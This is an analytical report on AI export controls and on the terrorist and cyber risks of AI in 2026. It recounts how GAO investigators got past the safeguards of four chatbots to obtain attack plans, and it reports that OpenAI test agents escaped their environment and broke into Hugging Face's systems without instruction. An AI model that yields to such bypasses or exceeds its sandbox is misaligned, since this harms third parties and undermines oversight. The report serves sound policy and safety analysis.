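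BIS deliberately placed "no new restrictions" on using models through apps and APIs. It wanted people abroad to benefit from advanced models while the models' files stayed in secure places.

Training compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can calculate it from the number of chips and the time they ran. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a smaller model trained for a harmful task could be more dangerous than a larger general one. BIS repealed 4E091 in November 2026 without enforcing it, so the threshold was never tested in practice.

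### The letters of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, reportedly because of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The letter required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement applied to a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as to a customer in Toronto. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access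 to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called it the first export control to target specific AI models.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and the order took effect immediately. The company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Even passport checks would not have been enough, because the EAR don't count permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. API customers were a further problem because a request from a company's software might come from any of its employees. The National Law Review (2026) warned that businesses might have to control access inside their own automated tools. Reddie adds that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

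Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

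The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This order is understandable because officials could examine a list of organisations, but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had offered Fable 5.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main technical change, a new classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers). The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

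Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
- It will quickly report significant ways around its safeguards and patterns of misuse, and let the government test the fixes.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
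- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic's post sets no penalty for breaking these promises, but the company has a strong reason to keep them because the government has shown that it can take a model offline by sending a single letter.

### Whether giving access is an export

The law firm Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. Under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can temporarily control the export of emerging or foundational technologies if they are essential to national security. The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or be put to a military-intelligence use, in countries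 such as China and Russia.

Both grounds depend on an export, re-export or transfer, and it is unclear what Anthropic was exporting. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers or those of its cloud providers, and users of Fable 5 receive only its answers. An answer might need a licence if it contained controlled technical information, but the order covered every use of the model, including ordinary requests such as asking for a recipe.

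BIS's long-standing advice on cloud services supported this distinction. The Remote Access Security Act, then before Congress, also supported it, because BIS would not need the act if it already had the authority the letter relied on. BIS could tie its November remote-access limits to chip shipments, but Commerce had no shipment to regulate in June.

The government could try to classify the model as "technology", which the EAR define as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown says the letter doesn't identify any such item. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before models like this one existed.

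The government's best argument is that not having a model's weights may matter little to a foreign intelligence service if it can get the model to do the work it wants. On this view, giving a foreign national access resembles teaching them controlled technical knowledge, which already counts as a deemed export. However, the argument is better at explaining why Congress might want to regulate access than at showing that it already has.

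The order's worldwide scope was another problem, because section 744.22 is tied to particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported cyber capabilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but the firm knew of no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their purpose. The requirement covered even someone in Dublin asking for help with a letter, who posed no obvious risk of diversion to Russian military intelligence.

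On 18 June four Members of Congress (2026) asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2), and if not, why it could skip that process. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used its power over emerging technologies in this way, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

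Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly because it thought Commerce had exceeded its powers. Once Commerce lifted the controls, the company had much less to gain from a ruling.

### The security case and Anthropic's objection

A model that can find and exploit software flaws could do serious harm if its safeguards fail. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a broad enough way around Fable 5's safeguards could have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Officials might reasonably have wanted to stop access before investigating, because a successful attack, unlike a suspension of access, could not be undone. According to Axios, the administration also says Anthropic did not respond seriously when it learned of the problem.

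Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it knew of only a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It later tested several less capable models, its own and other companies', and said they could find the same flaws. If so, suspending access to Fable 5 did little to protect anyone, because attackers could get the same help from other models.

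Anthropic also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so if a single narrow bypass justified a recall, almost all new releases would stop. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Most of the public evidence about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in getting its models back online. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing its position, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

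The government has published much less. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries, but gave no details of the evidence. Earlier in 2026, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This history makes the missing evidence more important, though it doesn't show that the June order was retaliation. The Members of Congress asked whether other models had similar capabilities and whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard.

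A short suspension while officials assessed how serious the bypass was would be easier to defend than the order Lutnick issued. The bypass would have worked equally well for Americans and foreigners, so nationality had little to do with the danger. The outcome also suggests this, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised more testing, and the government dropped the nationality restriction entirely. Export law seems to have been useful mainly because it was quick and gave officials power over a company whose cooperation was only voluntary under the executive order of 2 June.

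### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping the weights secure doesn't stop a competitor from learning from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another:

1. It starts with a model it already has.
2. It sends a stronger model a large number of questions and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It adjusts its own model's parameters until that model gives similar answers.

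Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies distilling a rival's model without permission, which the main US developers' terms of service forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

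Distillation needs far less computing power than training a model from the beginning. If each of those exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would amount to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion in the earlier training example. One pass through them with the same 500-billion-parameter model would take:

6 × 500 billion × 16 billion = 4.8 × 10²² operations

The 757 H100s that a data centre can rent to a Chinese company under the November threshold could do this in less than two days. The developer would still need a good model to start with, and 16 billion tokens are too few to copy everything the stronger model can do. But distillation lets a developer with limited chips benefit from computing power that a US company has already paid for.

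In April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling US models on an industrial scale. It promised to share information with US developers and to consider ways to hold those responsible accountable. Export controls have done little to prevent distillation. ECCN 4E091 would not have helped, because it did not cover API access. The June letter covered foreign users' access, but only to two models and for 18 days. BIS's November rule lists "algorithmic theft" as a threat, but it restricts chips rather than queries to models.

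Developers therefore have to do most of the work of stopping it. They can limit how much each customer uses, look for accounts that behave alike, and hide a model's detailed reasoning. None of these measures is reliable, because developers may be unable to tell whether 10,000 accounts asking sensible programming questions belong to one competitor or to 10,000 programmers.

### Why chip controls barely reach non-state actors

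The AI Diffusion Rule claimed that limits on large groups of chips would help keep advanced models from "malicious state and non-state actors". That may be true of training, but hardly any terrorist group or criminal gang could afford the chips, even without US export controls. The 90-day training run described at the start needs about 14,500 H100s, which would cost roughly $510 million at the price in the Lui case.

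Running an existing model takes much less. One server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of:

8 × 15,832 = 126,656

That is about 1 percent of the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule. The server has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a 500-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with some left over for the computation. At half a byte per parameter, it could hold a model with about a trillion parameters, usually with some loss of quality. The server would cost about $280,000 at the Lui price, but an attacker could rent one for a few days instead.

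Smaller models don't need a server. A post listed in November on the blog of the programmer Willison (2026) describes using Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. Its 27 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at half a byte each. Laptops like this are far below the limits in 3A090.

The threshold also covers only customers from Macau or D:5 countries, so a gang in Spain could rent 100 servers in Frankfurt without triggering it. Even a group based in a D:5 country could use a single server in a large data centre and stay far below the threshold. Other laws, such as sanctions against terrorist organisations, might forbid the deal, but the data centre's operator would have to know who the customer was to comply.

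Chip rules strict enough to address this problem would cause a much larger one. A threshold low enough to cover one server would also cover thousands of universities, hospitals and small companies, and BIS would have to review their applications with its small staff. An attacker could still use a laptop or a stolen account.

Chip controls may still slow a developer that would publish a dangerous model, but distillation weakens even that protection by reducing the number of chips the developer needs.

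Controls on access affect attackers more directly, but the June order did not separate attackers from defenders. It required a licence for a British hospital's security team to use Fable 5, but not for an American extortionist. The extortionist lost access only because Anthropic shut the model off for everyone, and could still use another company's model or download one.

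## What governments have warned of, and on what evidence

Neither chip controls nor the June order against Anthropic did much to separate attackers from ordinary users, but officials kept warning about attackers throughout 2026. Some said that terrorists were already using AI, and others described attacks that nobody has yet carried out. Their claims are of four kinds:

- Observed use: someone has used AI in an attack or in preparing for one.
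- Measured capability: a test has shown that a model can do something harmful, or that it will help a user who asks.
- Expert forecast: informed people have estimated how likely something is, or when it will happen.
- Possibility: something could happen, but nobody has attached a date or a probability to it.

Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't prove another. For example, a test may show that a chatbot will explain how a weapon works. That wouldn't prove that any terrorist has asked it to, or that the chatbot is more useful than a web search.

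### The official warnings

On 14 May 2026, during a US-Chinese summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. AsiaOne reports that other officials feared criminals or terrorists could use Mythos, an Anthropic model, to disrupt markets and the global financial system. Mythos had shown its capability by finding serious flaws in software that banks and other companies relied on, but an attack on the financial system was only a possibility. Bessent sounded fairly calm. The Treasury was helping the 11 largest banks fix their software, and he expected a "smooth transition".

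In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave a firmer timetable. The agencies warned that models capable of major cyberattacks were months away, and that such attacks could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). This forecast covers what models will be able to do, and doesn't predict that anyone will launch such an attack. A hostile state could use the same models as easily as a gang could.

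Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of Britain's security service MI5, said in his annual speech in October that MI5 had caught terrorists "seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. This is a claim of observed use, though "seeking to" leaves open whether the AI helped them. He said the misuse that worried him most was AI's potential to change the danger from biological weapons, which he described as "not yet realised". According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he explained afterwards that unsophisticated attackers might gain dangerous knowledge if safeguards failed and that AI might also generate new pathogens, but he gave no date for either.

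The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with a secretariat at UK AISI, has the backing of many governments but doesn't speak for any one of them. It says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It also says that it is hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still limits attackers. The report is more definite about cyberattacks, stating that criminal groups were already using AI in their operations.

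UN officials told the Security Council in February that the Islamic State group and its affiliates were using advanced AI more, according to *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»* from the Greek news site Dnews.

| Who and when | Claim | Timing | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN officials, February 2026 | Islamic State is making more use of AI | Already happening | Observed use |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | Developers can't rule out that models would help novices make weapons | Models of 2025 | Measured capability, with an uncertain effect |
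| US officials, May 2026 | Criminals or terrorists could use Mythos against the financial system | None given | Possibility, based on a measured capability |
| Five Eyes, June 2026 | Models will be capable of attacks that overwhelm defences | Within months | Expert forecast |
| MI5, October 2026 | Terrorists have tried to use AI to plan attacks | Already happening | Observed use |
| MI5, October 2026 | AI could make biological weapons easier to obtain | None given | Possibility |

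Governments report seeing AI used for conventional attacks, propaganda and ordinary cybercrime, but their warnings about catastrophes are all forecasts or possibilities. When one speech includes both, readers can easily conclude that terrorists have already used AI to work on biological weapons, which McCallum did not say.

### The government's test of four chatbots

The most detailed official evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and audits for Congress. In December 2025, GAO scientists wrote in a short paper that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, then asked GAO to find out how someone might misuse commercial AI. GAO released the resulting report, GAO-27-108814, on 18 November 2026. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) gives its title as "Covert Testing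 Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans".

GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose four popular chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving explosives and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users, without telling the companies. All four chatbots' safeguards responded in some way, for instance by refusing a request. The investigators bypassed these safeguards and got usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk. GAO did not disclose its prompts or which chatbot produced which answers.

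The investigators then checked the plans by consulting experts, doing their own research and visiting sites. They judged the plans "largely viable". Some answers contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps, and for safety reasons the investigators did not test every instruction.

GAO concluded that real attackers who carried out the plans could have caused grave harm to the country's security and economy. Hassan went further, saying that a terrorist could get "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack from a chatbot in under 12 hours. Her account omits that the investigators assembled the plans themselves, adding outside sources and their own experience to the chatbots' answers. GAO also said the time needed would depend on the topic and the user's experience, and that it had not assessed whether an attack would succeed.

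IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* describes other limits of GAO's test. The results apply only to the chatbot versions available that spring. GAO tested the chatbots on different scenarios, so the results can't be used to rank them. GAO also acknowledged that it ran too few trials for statistical significance.

The small number of trials matters less than it may seem. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten such attempts, and the four attempts were independent, the investigators would have succeeded on all four chatbots only once in 10,000 tests:

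0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

If safeguards stopped half of all attempts, all four attempts would succeed only about 6 percent of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that a persistent team could get past the safeguards of spring 2026 more than half the time, at least on these two subjects.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports a better objection, from Anthropic, that GAO had no baseline and so did not measure uplift. A second team with a search engine but no chatbot would have provided that baseline. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

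OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. It reviewed 325 responses and reran the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which it said generally refused more often or suggested something safer. Nobody outside the company has verified this. OpenAI also identified three original responses that fell short of its policies. If those were among the 325, its safeguards failed in less than 1 percent of the reviewed responses by its own standard, yet the investigators still got what they wanted. An attacker can keep asking until they get the few useful answers they need. Some of the useful answers may also have looked harmless on their own.

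Google likewise said that GAO had tested older models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had improved every layer of its system since the tests, and that GAO's paid US accounts were lower-risk than free or foreign ones. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results. Even if these replies are all accurate, they don't establish that the newer safeguards would stop the same investigators, because GAO hasn't repeated the test.

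A pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, provides similar evidence. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*, researchers asked AI models to help prepare terrorist activity, and almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help. The organisation calls this help "uplift", but grading answers alone can't measure how much they would increase someone's ability to carry out an attack. It also points out that CAISI's agreements with developers cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, so the US government has no regular way to test how models respond to someone planning a bombing.

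### What armed groups have done with AI

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has published the most detailed account of a terrorist organisation using AI. She interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, including members of the faction affiliated with Islamic State. They told her that the group had used major commercial chatbots since 2023. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that fighters asked chatbots for help with captured weapons, explosives, tactics and avoiding detection, and used AI to study failed attacks.

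Former members described organised use of AI, with trainers from the wider Islamic State network, paid subscriptions to several services and special units that answered other fighters' questions. One commander said his unit had 23 people. Trained users could also get around safeguards. Earlier, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, had described AI use by African terrorist groups as emerging and showing "little sophistication".

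However, nearly all of this evidence comes from former members' accounts. *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* (Mohammed, 2026) reports that Juelich relied mainly on 57 interviews with the 27 people. She had no records from the AI companies to check their claims and did not measure whether attacks became more effective. The former members may misremember, or exaggerate how advanced their group was. ADF Magazine notes that they were last involved in 2024, so they couldn't describe how the group uses the far more capable models of 2026.

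Even an honest witness may not know what difference AI made. One former member said that the group used to send 200 fighters on a raid, once lost 60 of them, and learned from AI to sometimes send smaller units. A commander could also have learned that from the losses. Still, Juelich has studied the group for almost a decade, and former members of two hostile factions gave her similar accounts. The general claim that Boko Haram used chatbots for military advice is credible, but it is much less certain that this made the group deadlier.

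The evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT. If so, it isn't clear what ChatGPT added to the videos. Juelich also cites the Houthis, who used Anthropic's programming tool to write guidance software for a rocket. But the Houthis govern a large part of Yemen and have had Iranian support for years, so they aren't a good guide to what a small cell could do.

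Juelich says the cases she knows of have not reached the level of a mass-casualty attack. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that some of the group's former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but that its use of AI had remained conventional. That openness is evidence of motive, but it doesn't show that AI would give them the ability to use such weapons.

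### Whether AI will transform terrorism

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a more cautious assessment in July 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. In it, Subrahmanian (2026) argues that AI won't transform terrorism overnight and will probably make lower-level attackers modestly more competent. Much of the information chatbots provide is already online, though they can organise it faster and adapt it to the user. Many attacks fail because the attackers panic, lack experience or can't organise themselves, problems that a chatbot can do little to fix.

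He is also cautious about biological weapons. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in killing people indiscriminately on a vast scale, partly because they have their own supporters to protect. He worries more about cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake.

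Juelich's findings fit this view better than the headlines suggest. Subrahmanian accepts that small improvements matter when a capable group is already carrying out many attacks, as Boko Haram is. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, similarly calls AI a "force multiplier" that is less likely to produce new kinds of attack.

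They disagree mainly about whether small gains can add up to new abilities. Juelich argues that they can, and says that AI played an important part in teaching Boko Haram to use drones as weapons. If that is right, a group could gain an ability it previously lacked by asking a series of harmless-looking questions. But militants had armed cheap drones for years before chatbots existed, so her example shows only that AI sped up the spread of a known technique. Stronger evidence would be a case in which AI helped a group overcome an obstacle that had defeated similar groups.

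Terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke think AI is especially useful to decentralised movements such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State, whose followers often plan attacks alone and benefit from anything that makes planning easier. They reject both "narratives of pandemonium" and naive optimism.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The observed cases support this, since they all involve conventional weapons. The argument for concentrating on biological weapons is that one successful attack could kill far more people, so even a small probability matters. Companies and governments could address both kinds of attack, but GAO's results suggest that less work has gone into safeguards against conventional ones.

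### Predictions that could turn out to be wrong

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack might happen. Juelich co-wrote the paper, so it and her interviews are not independent sources.

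In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds he took from laws on frontier AI. Many people imagine something far larger when officials speak of catastrophe. A large cyberattack could exceed the financial threshold without hurting anyone.

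Casper predicts that the attackers will use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This prediction is less bold than it sounds, because it rules out only a well-protected closed model. After an attack, people would also be tempted to say that any model involved must have had poor safeguards, so a fair test would require someone to rate each model's safeguards beforehand. The predictions describe how an attack would happen, so they can't be tested unless one occurs.

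Some forecasts give a single probability for very different outcomes. In late 2025, MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, including "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers states as well as terrorists. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Each probability is therefore the chance of any of these outcomes, not of a million deaths specifically.

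If none of the 18 catastrophes had happened by the end of 2030, that would count against the experts, but not decisively. Suppose each had exactly a 10 percent chance and they were independent. The chance of avoiding all of them would be:

0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15

Even if the experts' estimates are right, there is about a 15 percent chance that none of the harms occurs, and the chance is higher once we account for the overlap between the risks. For weapons and cyberattacks alone, reaching 2030 without an incident would be very little evidence against the estimates, because something with a 10 percent chance of happening usually doesn't happen.

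### Why officials warn, and how to check them

A security chief loses little by warning of an attack that never comes, but may face an inquiry after failing to warn of one that does. This makes warnings more frequent than attacks, which is reasonable if the attacks would be terrible. It also means that a warning by itself is weak evidence that an attack is likely.

A warning can also serve an official's policy goals, though that doesn't make it false. McCallum announced a new AI threat centre in the same speech as his warning. Hassan wants legislation, and she will soon chair the Senate's homeland security committee. Bessent raised the issue of non-state actors at a summit where the United States was negotiating with its main rival, and said in the same interview that keeping the US lead over China was "of utmost importance". The Five Eyes warning came 11 days after the Commerce Department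 restricted Anthropic's models. The warning and the restrictions may have rested on the same intelligence, or the warning may have made the restrictions easier to defend.

US officials also have an incentive to sound reassuring about AI products already on sale, because the administration wants to promote the country's AI industry. Bessent said he did not want to "stifle innovation".

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows the danger of trusting claims that outsiders can't check. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recalls that US officials feared Iraq would give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, but Iraq turned out to have none. Over the next two decades, terrorists managed only crude weapons of this kind. Outsiders can test many of the AI warnings, which is a good reason to treat them differently. The article takes them more seriously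 for a weaker reason, which is that they come from industry leaders rather than politicians. Company leaders know their models well, but a warning also advertises how powerful a product is, and a company preparing to sell shares has a legal motive to disclose every risk it can think of. Anthropic, for example, tells investors in its prospectus that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity".

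The Five Eyes forecast is the easiest to check because the agencies gave a timeframe of months. If independent tests in late 2027 still found no model capable of such attacks, the forecast would have failed. The agencies would first have to define what counts as overwhelming a government's defences, or they could claim they were right after any serious breach. Tests of hacking skill can only partly check the forecast, since defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws.

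McCallum warned about biological weapons without saying when an attack might happen, so a year without one can't refute his warning. Controlled trials could weaken it, though, if they found that AI doesn't help novices with laboratory work. GAO's results make his warning about safeguards failing more plausible, but only for conventional attacks.

AI companies could do the most to check the claims about Boko Haram. They could search old accounts for the pattern that former members describe, in which many people use a few paid subscriptions to ask about weapons. Finding such accounts would support the testimony with records of actual use. A search that found none would be harder to interpret, because the group reportedly used privacy tools and companies may have deleted the records.

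A warning can also prevent the attack it describes. Banks repaired their software after officials warned about Mythos, so the lack of a financial attack since then could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs worked. Bank records of blocked attempts would help show which is true, but banks rarely publish them.

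## AI and cyberattacks by non-state actors

Criminals already use AI to break into organisations, steal data and demand money. In government tests, the newest models have taken over simulated company networks without human help. A catastrophic attack would require a capable model without working safeguards and a user who wants to do more damage than a thief does.

### The stages of an attack

A serious attack on an organisation usually takes several steps. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by a US contractor that sells cyber services, lists seven:

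1. Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target.
2. Initial access: the attacker gets into a first machine or account.
3. Foothold: the attacker makes sure of being able to stay.
4. Credential access: the attacker obtains passwords or other proof of identity.
5. Privilege escalation: the attacker gains an administrator's powers.
6. Lateral movement: the attacker spreads to other machines.
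7. Objective: the attacker takes control of the network.

People have tried using AI at every stage of a cyberattack. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use, seen in about two-thirds of the accounts, was building tools for attacks, such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

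These figures are better evidence of what attackers want from AI than of how much it helps them. Programmers use Claude heavily, so building tools was likely to be the most common use, and the sample leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch. Anthropic concludes that the most dangerous users now stand out more for how well they coordinate AI systems than for their technical skill. If that is right, a well-organised gang no longer needs many expert hackers.

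### How long a task a model can complete

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, rates a set of self-contained hacking tasks by how long each would take a human expert. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Its February 2026 estimate, based on models since late 2024, was 4.7 months, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Tasks become about 2.8 times longer in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9 times longer at the faster one. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5 months, so it doesn't depend on a single good result.

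Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but the tasks were too short to measure by how much. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its limit could be, for example, 15 hours or 50 hours.

UK AISI had also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable with those of older models. Without the cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a limit. However, it had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The tasks also cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

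### Attacks on simulated networks

UK AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, to test whether a model can combine these skills. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the later results.

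| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

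The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and succeeded in about half their attempts, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is more convincing, because the April version never finished that range and got stuck in the ordinary office computers. Cooling Tower is also closer to the catastrophes officials worry about, since it simulates an organisation that runs industrial machinery.

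### What a range without live defenders leaves out

In both of these ranges, the model starts with access to the network. Nobody is watching for intruders, no security software gets in the way, and the model loses nothing by doing things that would set off alarms. A real attacker has to worry about each of those alarms. Suppose every one of the 32 steps had a 5 percent chance of alerting someone who would then shut the attacker out. The chance of finishing unnoticed would be:

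0.95³² ≈ 0.19

A model that could perform every step perfectly would then fail in about four attempts out of five.

Zero Energy, a test range that UK AISI spent five months building with the US security company SpecterOps, fills part of this gap. Its machines run automated protection software, its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and it has no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to beat the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

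Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

The test was easier than the institute had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and that the network, which still had no security team, had no cloud services or real users.

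The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British companies' networks on their own. One reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, is that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

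*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests outside the ranges, on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the hardest level. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack the company, so the incident is not evidence about criminals, but it shows that at least one real company's defences could fail against AI agents.

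All this makes the Five Eyes agencies' June forecast of much more capable models look reasonable, but the part about overwhelming defences remains untested.

### What criminals have done

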